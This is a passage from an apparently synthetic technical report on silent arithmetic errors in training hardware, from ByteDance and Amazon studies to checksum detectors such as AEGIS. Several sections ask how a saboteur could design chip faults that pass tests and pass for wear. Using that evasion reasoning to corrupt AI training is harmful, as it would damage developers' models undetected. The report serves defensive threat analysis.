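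The long tests are still needed alongside the short ones. Meta engineer Harish Dixit, in Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, said that testing during normal work would find 70% of the fleet's corruptions within 15 days, and that only out-of-service tests could find the rest. At the time, each machine had out-of-service tests about once every six months, so a bad core could run for months between them. More frequent tests take more computing time. At Alibaba, one regular round took 10.55 hours per processor, although 560 of the 633 test programs had found no faults in the part of the fleet with detailed records. Wang and colleagues cut a round to about an hour by concentrating on the programs that did find faults, and caught more errors in their trials. Zheng and colleagues found that the usual synthetic tests miss some defective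 GPUs.

### What this means for a tampered chip

Core 59 reported no errors, and a chip deliberately altered to compute wrongly would not report any either. Error logs therefore offer no protection against tampering. Screening offers some protection because it removes any chip that fails its tests, whatever caused the fault, as the cancelling hypothesis predicts.

A saboteur with access to the chip's design, manufacture or low-level software would still need a fault that doesn't appear during tests, and accidental faults in Alibaba's chips show that this is possible. Among those faults, the ones that needed the most heat to appear tended to occur least often, so the faults that were hardest to detect generally did the least damage. A deliberate fault need not follow that pattern. The natural defence is to check the results of real training work as well as tests, since a fault that appears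 in neither does no harm.

Tampering with a whole batch of processors would raise the batch's failure rate, but engineers could reasonably blame a bad design, because Alibaba's failure rates already vary more than a hundredfold between chip designs. They might never find out otherwise, because Alibaba returns a suspect processor to the manufacturer when it cannot explain the fault with reasonable effort. This makes sense for ordinary defects, since the manufacturer knows the chip best. But if the tampering happened at the manufacturer, Alibaba would be sending the evidence back there.

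## ByteDance's defective GPUs: how often they compute wrongly and how it shows

The GPUs that train large models also compute wrongly, and some of the most detailed evidence comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Its engineers and their university partners presented two studies at OSDI, a computer systems conference, in July 2026. Lei and colleagues counted incidents across the company's training jobs, and Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs individually.

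### Counting the incidents

Lei and colleagues built checks into ByteDance's training software to detect wrong results while jobs ran. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the checks confirmed 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN, and training continued through the other 15.

That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The table converts this into the time between incidents on a run the size of Llama 3's and on a run of 100,000 GPUs. It assumes that the two halves of ByteDance's deployment had equal GPU-hours.

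| Count | GPU-hours per incident | On 16,384 GPUs | On 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, all 18 incidents | 1.9 million | 5 days | 19 hours |
| First half of the deployment (13) | 1.3 million | 3.4 days | 13 hours |
| Second half (5) | 3.5 million | 9 days | 35 hours |
| Visible failures only (3) | 11.7 million | 30 days | 5 days |
| Llama 3 run (6) | 3.5 million | 9 days | 35 hours |

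ByteDance's overall rate is nearly twice Llama 3's, but its GPUs weren't necessarily worse, because Meta's six cases all stopped the job. If ByteDance had counted only visible failures, it would have reported three cases, a rate less than a third of Meta's. Chance could easily explain even that gap, since the counts are only three and six.

The rate also depends on how long an operator has been looking for faulty GPUs. ByteDance removed them as it found them, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. A study of only the first half would have reported a rate more than twice as high as a study of only the second.

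The full count of 18 defective GPUs is probably too low. To save computing time, the software ran its more compute-intensive checks on only a sample of operations. Other tests exposed one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that the checks did not cover. A looser statistical check raised another 21 warnings. Eleven of them led to GPUs with reproducible faults, but six came from a single GPU that looked suspicious for a month, and offline tests never confirmed a fault in it.

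Other counts are harder to turn into rates. Zheng and colleagues' diagnosis tool had found 40 defective GPUs by the time they submitted their paper. A third ByteDance paper at the same conference, *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports 21 faulty machines. Neither paper gives the GPU-hours for its total, and the two counts may overlap. Tyagi and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, but they do not say how many chips it covers.

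Lei and colleagues do not say how many GPUs they monitored either. If they monitored about 10,000, the size of the largest jobs they describe, the 13 faulty GPUs would be 1.3 per thousand, close to Meta's figure of one fault per thousand devices. If they monitored more, the rate would be lower.

### Faults that stay with the chip

Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPU, at intervals from seconds to days. They concluded that the cause was lasting damage to particular chips. A soft error, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, should not keep recurring on the same chip.

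These faults can disappear for a while. ByteDance's diagnostic tool found a memory fault on one GPU, but after a restart the GPU passed every offline test. A month later it was corrupting training again, and the tool reported the same fault.

In one case, the engineers traced a faulty GPU's errors in a matrix multiplication to the matrix circuits of one execution unit, number 94. The wrong numbers in the result formed a regular pattern, mostly in runs of four. When the engineers ran the same inputs through the unit's other arithmetic circuits, the answers were right.

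Another GPU had a memory fault that flipped a single bit in a stored number, and error-correcting code did not catch it. This kind of corruption seems to be rarer, since Zheng and colleagues found no memory faults among their 23 GPUs.

### What the 23 GPUs had in common

Only a quarter of the defects that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared during burn-in, before the GPUs entered service. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after around a year. Alibaba, by contrast, caught 90% of its faulty CPUs before they entered service.

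Zheng and colleagues attribute the defects that appeared late to wear. According to the manufacturer's analysis, heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of a chip's circuits until some of the arithmetic goes wrong. The error rate typically rose once a GPU had started to fail, which fits this explanation. But some of these defects may have been there from the start and gone undetected, because burn-in tests miss most defective GPUs.

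Whether a GPU failed depended on what it was calculating. Four of the 23 first showed errors in matrix multiplication, the most common operation in training. All four multiplied correctly in bfloat16, but each failed in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. A test that used only bfloat16 would have missed all four. Bfloat16 multiplication can also fail, as it did on execution unit 94.

The input values mattered too. In one set of tests, one GPU got 32-bit multiplication wrong only when the inputs were in certain ranges, while two others failed in every range. The errors varied in size from enormous to less than a thousandth.

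Zheng and colleagues measured how often each GPU failed by replaying the training work that had first made it suspect. The worst GPUs gave a wrong result on every replay, while the lowest error rate was one in 100 million replays. At that rate, a test that repeated the faulty calculation a thousand times a second would take about 28 hours, on average, to produce one error.

Standard monitoring detected none of this. The GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and ECC counts were normal, and their performance counters, status registers and hardware error reports looked the same as those of healthy chips.

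### Ten runs from one checkpoint

The loss spiked in one of ByteDance's training runs. When the engineers restarted it from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, the loss spiked again in a similar way. This looked like a software bug, which would normally cause a spike at the same point each time. But the third and fourth runs went smoothly, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware. They continued to ten runs, and the loss spiked in the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth, at completely different steps from the earlier failures. They then stopped training and took the affected servers offline, and tests confirmed that a GPU was defective.

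Spikes that appear at different steps when engineers rerun a job are good evidence of a hardware fault, but not proof. Zhou and colleagues describe a software bug whose symptoms also moved between reruns. The bug was in a standard PyTorch routine and had gone unfixed for seven years. It corrupted a few numbers, and only when operations on the GPU happened to overlap in a certain way. Engineers spent five days on it without finding the cause.

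Engineers have good reason to suspect software first. Zhou and colleagues list 11 difficult failures with reliable records of how long the diagnosis took. Ten came from software or its configuration, and one was silent corruption. Hardware faults may be underrepresented because engineers had taken these cases to a software debugging tool. But Altenbernd and colleagues note that many unstable runs result from the model's design, the data or the training settings.

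The one hardware case took 14 days to diagnose by hand, longer than any other case. It involved a mixture-of-experts model, in which each piece of text goes to a few specialised parts of the network. A single wrong bit sent one piece to the wrong part. About 30 operations later, two blocks of data no longer matched in size, and the program reported an error. Zheng and colleagues describe what may be the same incident. The code where the program crashed was correct, so the error message would have led an engineer to the wrong part of the program.

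Repeating the job on fewer GPUs does not reliably show whether one is faulty either. When Zheng and colleagues compared runs on 64 and 128 GPUs, changing the number of GPUs shifted the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

### Tests that pass bad chips

Operators can also take GPUs out of training and test them directly, but the three methods Zheng and colleagues tried each missed more than 60% of the GPUs with confirmed defects. The manufacturer's tools found 30% of them, a popular stress test called GPU-Burn found 20%, and a method that searches for inputs likely to expose errors found 37.5%.

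Lei and colleagues got a similar result from a smaller sample. They ran the manufacturer's thorough diagnostics, which took hours, on eight machines that had corrupted training. The diagnostics flagged two of the eight.

These figures make the tests look worse than they are. ByteDance stress-tests its GPUs before they join a training cluster, so the eight machines had already passed once, and the most easily found defects had already been screened out. Lei and colleagues suggest this is probably why an earlier ByteDance study found a detection rate of about 70%. The 21 faulty machines that Zhou and colleagues report had all passed the manufacturer's checks, but machines that failed those checks would never have entered training, so the figure shows that some faulty machines get through without showing what share do.

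The lower figures are the relevant ones for sabotage, because a saboteur would presumably design a fault to pass the tests a buyer is known to run.

### What a deliberate fault would have to resemble

To pass for one of ByteDance's defects, a deliberate fault would have to be rare, stay with one device, and depend on the data. It could begin at almost any time, since many of the accidental faults were discovered only after months of service. It would not need to come with signs of overheating or memory errors, because the real defects showed neither. A saboteur would need access to the chip's design or manufacture, or to the software that controls it.

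If ByteDance found such a fault, it would normally remove the GPU and send it for repair. Even the detailed work on execution unit 94 showed where the fault was but not what had caused it. This strongly supports the hiding hypothesis, as long as only one or two chips are involved.

Tampering would be harder to mistake for wear if it caused the same fault on several chips. The eight machines that Lei and colleagues tested had a variety of faults, in matrix multiplication, memory and other operations. In the two cases where they identified the faulty execution unit, it was number 81 on one machine and number 94 on the other. If the same unit failed in the same way on five GPUs, engineers would probably suspect a design flaw first, but they would at least be looking for a common cause. They would notice the similarity only if they diagnosed each GPU in enough detail, which an operator in a hurry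 may not do.

The number of faulty chips also limits how many tampered chips a saboteur can add. At ByteDance's rate of 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, a run like Llama 3's would turn up about eight faulty GPUs in 54 days, so adding eight tampered ones would double the total.

### How much damage the pattern allows

ByteDance's 13 faulty GPUs caused 18 confirmed incidents, or about 1.4 each. They may have made many more errors that the checks did not sample, but a fault confined to one device can do no further harm once the operator removes that device from the cluster.

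Rare errors also do less damage. In simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, defects that struck in up to 1% of training steps had no measurable effect on the model's prediction error, and harm appeared only at rates of 5% and above. With ten-second steps, 1% is an error about every 17 minutes and 5% is one about every three minutes. A GPU that went wrong once a day would affect about 0.01% of steps, far below either level. But some of ByteDance's GPUs repeated their errors within seconds, which would put them well above both.

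The simulations do not show that rare errors are harmless in a frontier run. Some of the simulated models had normal prediction error but still did worse on two language tests. The larger of the two tiny models was also somewhat more likely to be degraded at the end of training.

Even a rare error can waste substantial training time if it forces the operator back to an earlier checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues consider a GPU whose errors visibly affect the loss only once in about 10,000 steps. They estimate that ten or more checkpoints may be corrupt by the time the effect appears, and that retraining takes about 1.5% of a full run. For a 54-day run, that would be about 20 hours. They call this estimate optimistic and say the actual figure was a lot higher, and the search for the faulty GPU can take longer than the retraining. Still, a single retraining on this scale would delay a frontier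 project by days at most.

A saboteur therefore has to choose between a fault that rarely acts, which is hard to find but does little damage, and one that acts every few minutes, which can do more damage but gives the operator many more chances to catch it. ByteDance caught the 15 silent incidents because it was checking results during training. An operator who relied on crashes, loss curves and offline tests could have missed most of them, and a fault that acted often enough to matter might then have stayed in the cluster for months.

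Altering many GPUs at once would get around some of these limits, but the faults would no longer fit the pattern that makes a single one look accidental. It could help a saboteur in one case, where every replica has the same fault. ByteDance finds bad chips by comparing replicas that should give identical results, so the comparison would show nothing wrong. Zheng and colleagues assume that defects are rare and independent, so that at least one replica is healthy. As a fallback, they test the GPUs against machines known to be good and use the manufacturer's diagnostics. That would work only if the saboteur had not reached those machines and the diagnostics could detect the fault.

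## Amazon's training runs on faulty chips: what wrong arithmetic does to a model

ByteDance removed GPUs once it had confirmed they were faulty, so its records do not show how undetected faults would have affected the models. Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, tested this by training language models on machines known to compute wrongly. In some of the runs, they left every error in place.

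### Fifteen faulty nodes

A cloud provider tests its servers, or nodes, before customers use them and again when customers return them. One test is a small training run whose results must match stored correct values. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes that had failed because of silent corruption. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail only after training work.

The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and ran the same job on both, with the same data and order of operations. Healthy nodes always produced results identical to the last bit, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

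Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to the ones before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the first experiment, the researchers compared the two nodes' results after each part and replaced wrong values with the correct ones, so that they could count errors at their source. Three of the faulty nodes made no errors in this test. On the median node, about two in every billion values from the forward pass of attention were wrong. On the worst node, Node 11, 2.9% were wrong.

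The errors varied even more in size. At each node's worst moment, the wrong values were off by an average of less than 2% on Node 15 and nearly ten trillion times the correct value on Node 9.

The second experiment used a model with about 8 billion weights. This time the researchers let errors run through a whole training step, measured the damage to the gradient, and then reset the weights to the correct ones. Their measure was

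noise ratio = ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖,

where g is the list of correct gradients, g′ is the faulty node's list, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The highest ratio on any step was 5.1%, on Node 11, and eight of the 15 nodes never reached 1%. A 5.1% error can turn the direction of the gradient by at most about three degrees.

In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues left all errors uncorrected for 2,500 steps. The loss on every faulty node stayed almost identical to the loss on its healthy partner, but the weights drifted apart. Node 13 matched its partner exactly for 450 steps, then diverged quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar speeds, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. The researchers conclude that an error only starts the divergence. Slightly different weights produce a slightly different gradient on the next step, so the gap keeps growing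 even without further errors.

Drift is therefore poor evidence of damage, because training on the same data in a different order would also produce different weights. A better test is whether the model performs worse.

### Two failures in 90 runs

To check performance, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on the 15 faulty nodes. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a narrower task. They did one run on each node for each of six sets of multiple-choice questions, or 90 runs in total.

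In 28 of the 90 runs, the model gave exactly the same answers as the one trained on healthy hardware. In another 60, the answers differed but the scores were normal. The largest drop was 2.8 percentage points, whereas reshuffling the data on a healthy node moved one score by 3.7 points. The other two runs, both on Node 6, produced models that got every question wrong.

| Node | Wrong values in forward attention | Worst gradient error | Score on CosmosQA, one of the six tasks |
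|---|---|---|---|
| Node 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| Node 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| Node 9 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.7% | 90.0% |
| Node 6 | 1 in 580 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| Node 2 | None seen | 0.2% | 90.8% |
| Healthy node | None | None | 90.8% |
| Healthy node, data reshuffled | None | None | 89.5% |

Node 6 was one of the milder nodes by both measures of error, yet it did the most harm. On CosmosQA, its model's loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, which left no time to recover. The loss on nodes 4 and 7 spiked midway through fine-tuning on the same task, and those models recovered. The number of wrong values evidently did not predict the outcome well, so a saboteur who could control only the error rate could not have predicted the result.

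Anyone who tested the two ruined models would have noticed the failure, because they scored zero, which is worse than random guessing. The operator would have lost the time needed to fine-tune again.

These experiments may understate the danger. The pre-training runs covered only the first 2.5% of a learning schedule designed for 100,000 steps. Overwriting values in the first experiment also slowed the chips, which made errors rarer. Node 14, for example, made very few errors in that experiment but had a wrong gradient on every step of the second. The experiments may also overstate the danger, because each model ran entirely on one faulty node, while in a large run thousands of healthy chips would do most of the computation.

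### Unstable training is more fragile

Ma and colleagues saw loss spikes on some fine-tuning tasks and none in pre-training, which suggests the effect of an error depends on how stable the training is. Later experiments at Amazon tested this on 12 faulty nodes by varying the training settings of a 24-layer model. These settings included the learning rate, η in the update rule, and β2, which sets how slowly the influence of past gradients' sizes fades. Raising β2 from 0.95 to 0.999 lengthens the half-life of that influence from about 14 steps to about 690.

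| Learning rate | β2 | Worst final loss on a faulty node, compared with a healthy one | Faulty nodes more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | Training diverged on one node | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 3.08% higher | 6 |

The highest learning rate, which produced the best model on healthy hardware, also caused the most severe problems on faulty hardware. A developer that tunes its settings for speed may therefore unknowingly make its run more sensitive to silent errors.

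Most of the problems arose early in training. When training continued on the faulty nodes from a healthy node's checkpoint at step 2,000, after the initial warm-up, with the same high learning rate, the worst final loss was only 0.05% above normal.

A faulty chip can also pass a test on a small model and fail on a larger one. One node made no errors on the 24-layer model, which represents each token with 2,304 numbers. On a model that uses 6,144 numbers per token, the same node produced exploding gradients and then NaN. Skipping the steps with NaN did not prevent the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps. The larger model may have used more of the chip's circuits, or its calculations may have come closer to the limits of the number format.

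### Errors inserted on purpose

Three studies from 2026 inserted errors into calculations on healthy GPUs, because researchers cannot choose when a real defect causes an error or which number it changes.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models on one GPU. In a model with 60 million weights, flips in the sign, the fraction or the three lowest exponent bits had no noticeable effect on the final loss, even though flipping one of those exponent bits can make a number 16 times too large or too small. Flips in the next two exponent bits raised the loss, and flips in the top three produced NaN.

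They then took one damaging bit and varied how often it flipped during 1,000 steps of training.

| How often the fault struck | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.30 |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 step in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers inserted a fault about once every 100 steps, at the points in the calculation where faults did the most harm. Each fault lasted one to five steps. The final loss rose by 0.11 for the 60-million-weight model, 0.12 for a 350-million-weight model, and 0.08 for one with 1.3 billion weights. The damaged models ended with the loss that a healthy run reaches 3,000 to 4,000 steps sooner, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average.

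At ten seconds a step, 40 steps take under seven minutes. Stops in the Llama 3 run delayed it by at most 17 minutes each on average. To delay a run by a week, a saboteur would need about 1,500 such faults, or one every 51 minutes for 54 days. This conversion is rough. Healthy replicas would dilute many of the errors in a large run, but the training loss also falls more slowly late in training, so the same gap would then take more steps to make up.

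Tyagi and colleagues studied permanent defects by simulating more than 6,000 faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, recording the wrong outputs, and replaying those error patterns during training. The outcome depended heavily on the number format. The table gives their results for a model with 124 million weights. FP16 is a 16-bit format with more fraction bits and fewer exponent bits than bfloat16, and FP8 uses eight bits.

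| Number format | Error within 1% of normal | Finished with a changed model | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

With FP8, almost every fault either crashed the run or did no measurable harm. If this holds for larger models, shorter number formats make silent sabotage harder, because faults that would have damaged the model unnoticed crash the run instead.

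The minority of models that changed could be very bad. When a defect occurred on every step in FP16, the median model was nearly normal, with a perplexity of 28.58 against 28.54 without faults. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) But the worst 5% of the models had a perplexity of 192 or more. In some runs the loss settled above its normal level without producing NaN. An operator would recognise that damage only if they knew what the loss should have been.

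In other runs even the loss looked normal, while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free model. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this drift is often harmless, but these models also scored lower on two language tests. Those scores are the best evidence in any of these studies for damage that doesn't show in the loss curve at all. They come from a single model with 355 million weights, because the smaller model was too weak to give meaningful scores.

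Xia and colleagues compared sparse errors with dense ones. They trained Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, two small open model designs, from random weights. Between steps 1,221 and 2,035 they inserted errors 813 times, each time corrupting either 10 values (sparse) or 100,000 (dense). The dense errors destroyed both runs. With sparse errors, the Llama model's loss was at one point 0.12 above normal but finished 0.017 above, so most of the damage had faded. The Qwen model's loss finished 0.023 above normal.

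They also found that the largest immediate effects often faded. Attention uses sets of numbers called queries and keys to determine how much weight each token gives to the others, and a third set, called values, to carry the content. In tests on two models with about 130 million weights, errors in values or in the feed-forward part made the loss jump, but the effect faded. Errors in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Repeated fault-free runs of these models finished within 0.0005 of each other, so even a clearly detectable effect could be small.

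The three studies disagree about which errors are dangerous. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the backward pass caused almost all the lasting damage. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass could be serious, while errors in the weight gradients, the last product of the backward pass, had little effect. Differences in set-up probably explain part of the disagreement. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so a bad gradient was not averaged with correct ones from other GPUs, and they corrupted the work of only a small part of the chip. Tyagi and colleagues used 16 GPUs and faults that could corrupt a whole row of numbers at once.

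### Why training absorbs most errors

Averaging over the replicas dilutes a lone error, but it works best for errors that appear late in the step. An error in the forward pass spreads through the rest of that replica's calculation before the averaging, so it can affect many gradients at once.

**Normalisation** limits how far a huge value can travel. Between its layers, a model rescales the n numbers that represent each token so that their typical size is one. A common version is

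x_i → x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n).

Suppose a token has 4,096 numbers of about size one, and a fault turns one of them into a million. Normalization divides every number by their root mean square, now about 15,600, so the next calculation receives 64 instead of a million. The other 4,095 numbers shrink almost to zero, which ruins that token, but each training step in Ma and colleagues' experiments contained about a million tokens. Zheng and colleagues note that this masking also makes a faulty GPU harder to find, because the evidence disappears a few operations after the error.

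**Gradient clipping** limits how much one bad step can do. Before each update, the software computes the norm ‖G‖ of the whole gradient and, if it exceeds a limit τ, multiplies the gradient by τ/‖G‖. In Altenbernd and colleagues' runs, the norm was normally about 2 and the limit was 1. Some faults pushed the norm to 10^19. Clipping then multiplied all the correct gradients by 10^−19, so the model learned practically nothing from that step, but the step also could not change the weights much. When the researchers switched clipping off, a single corrupted gradient stopped training permanently, because the optimizer scales down its steps for weights with large past gradients and had recorded an infinite gradient.

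Later training steps undo much of the remaining damage. For example, suppose a weight w has a best value w* and a gradient of h × (w − w*), where h is positive. If an error pushes w away from w*, each later step with learning rate η multiplies the distance between them by (1 − ηh). If η is small enough, w gradually returns to w*.

### Where the protection ends

These protections have gaps, and some can make an error worse. Any sum that includes NaN is itself NaN, so averaging spreads a NaN from one replica to all of them without diluting it. If one replica produces a gradient so large that the total norm becomes infinite, clipping scales the whole gradient by τ/‖G‖, which is then zero, and the step discards the work of every chip in the run.

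Gradients are also vulnerable to flipped exponent bits. Most are very small numbers, whose exponents contain more zeros in the positions that matter, so a random flip is more likely to enlarge them. Xia and colleagues multiplied all gradients by 2^15 during the backward pass and divided them by the same factor before the update. In the sparse test on the Llama model, this scaling alone cut the lasting rise in loss from 0.017 to 0.0003.

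An error that always points the same way defeats the repair by later steps. If every gradient for the weight w contains the same extra amount b, the weight stops moving when

h × (w − w*) + b = 0, so w = w* − b/h.

The weight settles at the wrong value and stays there as long as the error continues. More training does not help, because every new step contains the same error. This example is simplified, since real models have billions of weights that affect one another, but it shows why a small persistent error could matter more than a large one that occurs once.

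### From small models to frontier models

None of these studies measured how capable a large model is after a full training run with undetected errors. The largest model they tested had about 8 billion weights and trained for 2,500 steps. Tyagi and colleagues completed full training runs, but only of tiny models.

Some differences suggest that silent errors would do more harm at frontier scale. Large models are harder to train stably, and the Amazon experiments found that instability made silent errors more harmful. Larger calculations can trigger defects that smaller ones do not, and a run of several months gives a persistent error more time to do damage. Other differences suggest less harm. One bad chip among 16,384 does a tiny share of the work, whereas in most of these experiments the faulty hardware did all of it. The error rates in the experiments were also far above normal. Altenbernd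 and colleagues call theirs a stress test, and found no effect on the final loss at one fault per 1,000 steps. They also found that the rise in loss did not clearly grow with model size, though they trained the largest model only three times.

One ordinary defective chip seems unlikely to make a frontier model noticeably worse without first causing a visible spike, a crash or a NaN. But there is too little evidence to rule it out, particularly for an unstable run early in training.

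### What a saboteur could expect

The more a saboteur harms a model by corrupting its arithmetic, the easier the sabotage is to detect, and errors large enough to ruin the model quickly rarely stay hidden. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 13 were discovered because they interrupted a training job. The operator can then return to an earlier checkpoint, so the sabotage delays training but leaves the final model intact.

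Small random errors are much harder to detect, but nearly all of them do little harm because training compensates for them. In the fine-tuning runs on faulty nodes, they usually changed the model about as much as reshuffling the data would have. This supports the cancelling hypothesis even where nobody detects the fault.

It is unknown how a small, persistent error biased in one direction would affect a large model's capability. Averaging would still weaken the error if it affected only one replica, so serious damage would probably require the same error on many chips, which only someone with access to their design, manufacture or shared software could arrange. None of these experiments tested a deliberate error of this kind on a large model. The loss curve might not reveal it, since a developer training a new model has no fault-free copy to compare it with. The defence is again to compare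 results with healthy hardware, which exposes even a tiny error unless the saboteur has tampered with that hardware too.

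## Detectors at ByteDance and Google: catching wrong results while training runs

ByteDance and Google have found ways to check a live training run for silent errors while adding at most a few percent to its cost. An operator could catch most of these errors by running every calculation twice on different chips, but that would double the cost of training.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

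Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and algebra offers a cheap way to check it. Let A and B be two matrices and let 1 be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by 1 adds up each of its rows, and because the brackets in a matrix product can move,

(AB)1 = A(B1).

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side gets the same totals from A and B without computing AB. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so A(B1) gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

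| | Product AB | Total from the product | Total from the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19, 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2, correct | 43, 50 | 93 | 93 |
| Row 2, with 50 corrupted to 58 | 43, 58 | 101 | 93 |

The mismatch shows that row 2 is wrong. The same test on the columns would give 80 for column 2 instead of the correct 72, so the error must be where row 2 meets column 2. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes 69 billion multiplications, while A(B1) takes 17 million.

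Rounding makes the test less clear-cut. Bfloat16 stores numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128, so rounding can move each one by up to 1/256. In a row of 4,096 such numbers, the rounding errors typically add up to about 0.14, so a hardware error of 0.1 in a single number would be indistinguishable from rounding. If the operator tightened the tolerance enough to catch it, healthy chips would constantly set off false alarms.

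Lei and colleagues at ByteDance reduced the rounding noise that can hide errors by testing the GPU's results before their final rounding. The GPU multiplies bfloat16 numbers but adds up the results in a 32-bit format, and it rounds to bfloat16 only at the end. When they inserted errors about as large as the remaining rounding noise, the test on the 32-bit totals caught nearly all of them. A version that used the rounded totals did as well only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger.

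They also found a shortcut for attention. Let P be the matrix of attention weights, in which every row sums to one, and let Pᵀ be the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. In the backward pass, the GPU receives a gradient dO for the output of attention and computes the gradient dV = PᵀdO for the values that carry the content. Adding up the columns gives

1ᵀdV = 1ᵀPᵀdO = (P1)ᵀdO = 1ᵀdO.

The column totals must therefore be the same before and after the calculation. An error in an earlier step that stops the weights from adding up to one also breaks this equality, so a single comparison checks much of attention with little computation.

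Altenbernd and colleagues note that checksums work for linear operations but do not extend easily to non-linear ones. They add that the researchers who trained models on Amazon's faulty nodes had little success with checksums, perhaps because the faults were outside the circuits that multiply matrices.

### ByteDance's continuous checks

AEGIS, the system that detected ByteDance's 18 confirmed incidents, combines these quick tests with a slower confirmation. During a training step, it compares the two sets of totals for a sample of operations. If they differ by more than a tolerance based on recent rounding errors, AEGIS saves just enough data to repeat the suspicious part later. For a typical multiplication, it saves one row of A and the matching row of the result. It doesn't need to save B, which holds model weights that stay in memory.

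GPUs are briefly idle in every step while they wait for data from other parts of the model. AEGIS uses this time to repeat the saved calculation, and it reports a fault only if the two results differ by even one bit. This filters out false alarms from rounding, since healthy hardware rounds the same way both times.

AEGIS also compares results that training computes twice anyway. Keeping every intermediate result from the forward pass would take too much memory, so training software discards many and recomputes them in the backward pass. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint and checks that the fingerprints match. This works for operations without an algebraic shortcut, such as normalisation. It found 12 of the 18 incidents. The algebraic tests and related warnings found the other six, though ByteDance ran those tests on only a small sample of operations.

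Checking every matrix multiplication slowed training by about 2.4% on average in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. Checking only a sample slowed ByteDance's production jobs by 0.86%. On a 54-day run like Llama 3's, a 0.86% slowdown would add about 11 hours, less than the 20 hours that Zheng and colleagues estimate retraining would take after a single rare fault.

AEGIS is known to have missed one faulty GPU. Lei and colleagues found it through a search that combined periodic replays of whole training jobs with investigations of unexplained crashes. A fault rare enough to escape AEGIS could also escape this search.

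### Finding one machine among thousands

When a run produces a NaN or a strange loss, the operator has to find the machine responsible. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe an earlier method that groups the machines in two different ways. In their example, the operator divides 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four consecutive numbers and replays a shortened version of the job on each group. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails, the operator regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six and replays the job again. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 now fails, machine 13 is faulty, because it is the only one in both failed groups.

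ByteDance tried simpler remedies first, such as replacing machines that failed a health check, restarting the job or undoing recent code changes. Across 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of failures needed the two rounds of replay. Resolving a NaN took 71 minutes on average, whereas finding the machines behind one earlier case of silent corruption had taken more than eight hours of offline stress testing.

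The method works best with a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case. Two faulty machines could make two groups fail in each round, leaving four machines that might be faulty. More importantly, the fault has to appear during both replays. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much computing engineers lose to a defective GPU when they rely on this kind of replay. The estimates below are shares of the computing needed for a full training run.

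| Share of steps on which the fault visibly affects the loss | Corrupted checkpoints | Retraining | Diagnosis by plain replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | About 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 or more | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10 or more | 1.51% | 290% |

When a fault is ten times rarer, engineers have to replay ten times as many steps, on average, to see it once. In the last row, finding one faulty GPU would take nearly three times as much computing as the whole training run. For Llama 3, that would have occupied the entire cluster for 157 days. No operator would do this, since replacing every suspicious machine would be far cheaper.

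The retraining figures are less consistent. The first three rows imply a run of about 100,000 steps, so going back 10,000 steps should mean repeating about 10% of the run, not 1.51%. On a 54-day run, that is more than five days rather than 20 hours. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

How far an operator has to roll back also depends on whether they know which checkpoints are clean. Wang's system, SCOUT, marks a checkpoint as safe only after its replays have checked enough of the computation without finding an error. The operator can then return to the latest safe checkpoint instead of guessing.

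### Replaying a step bit for bit

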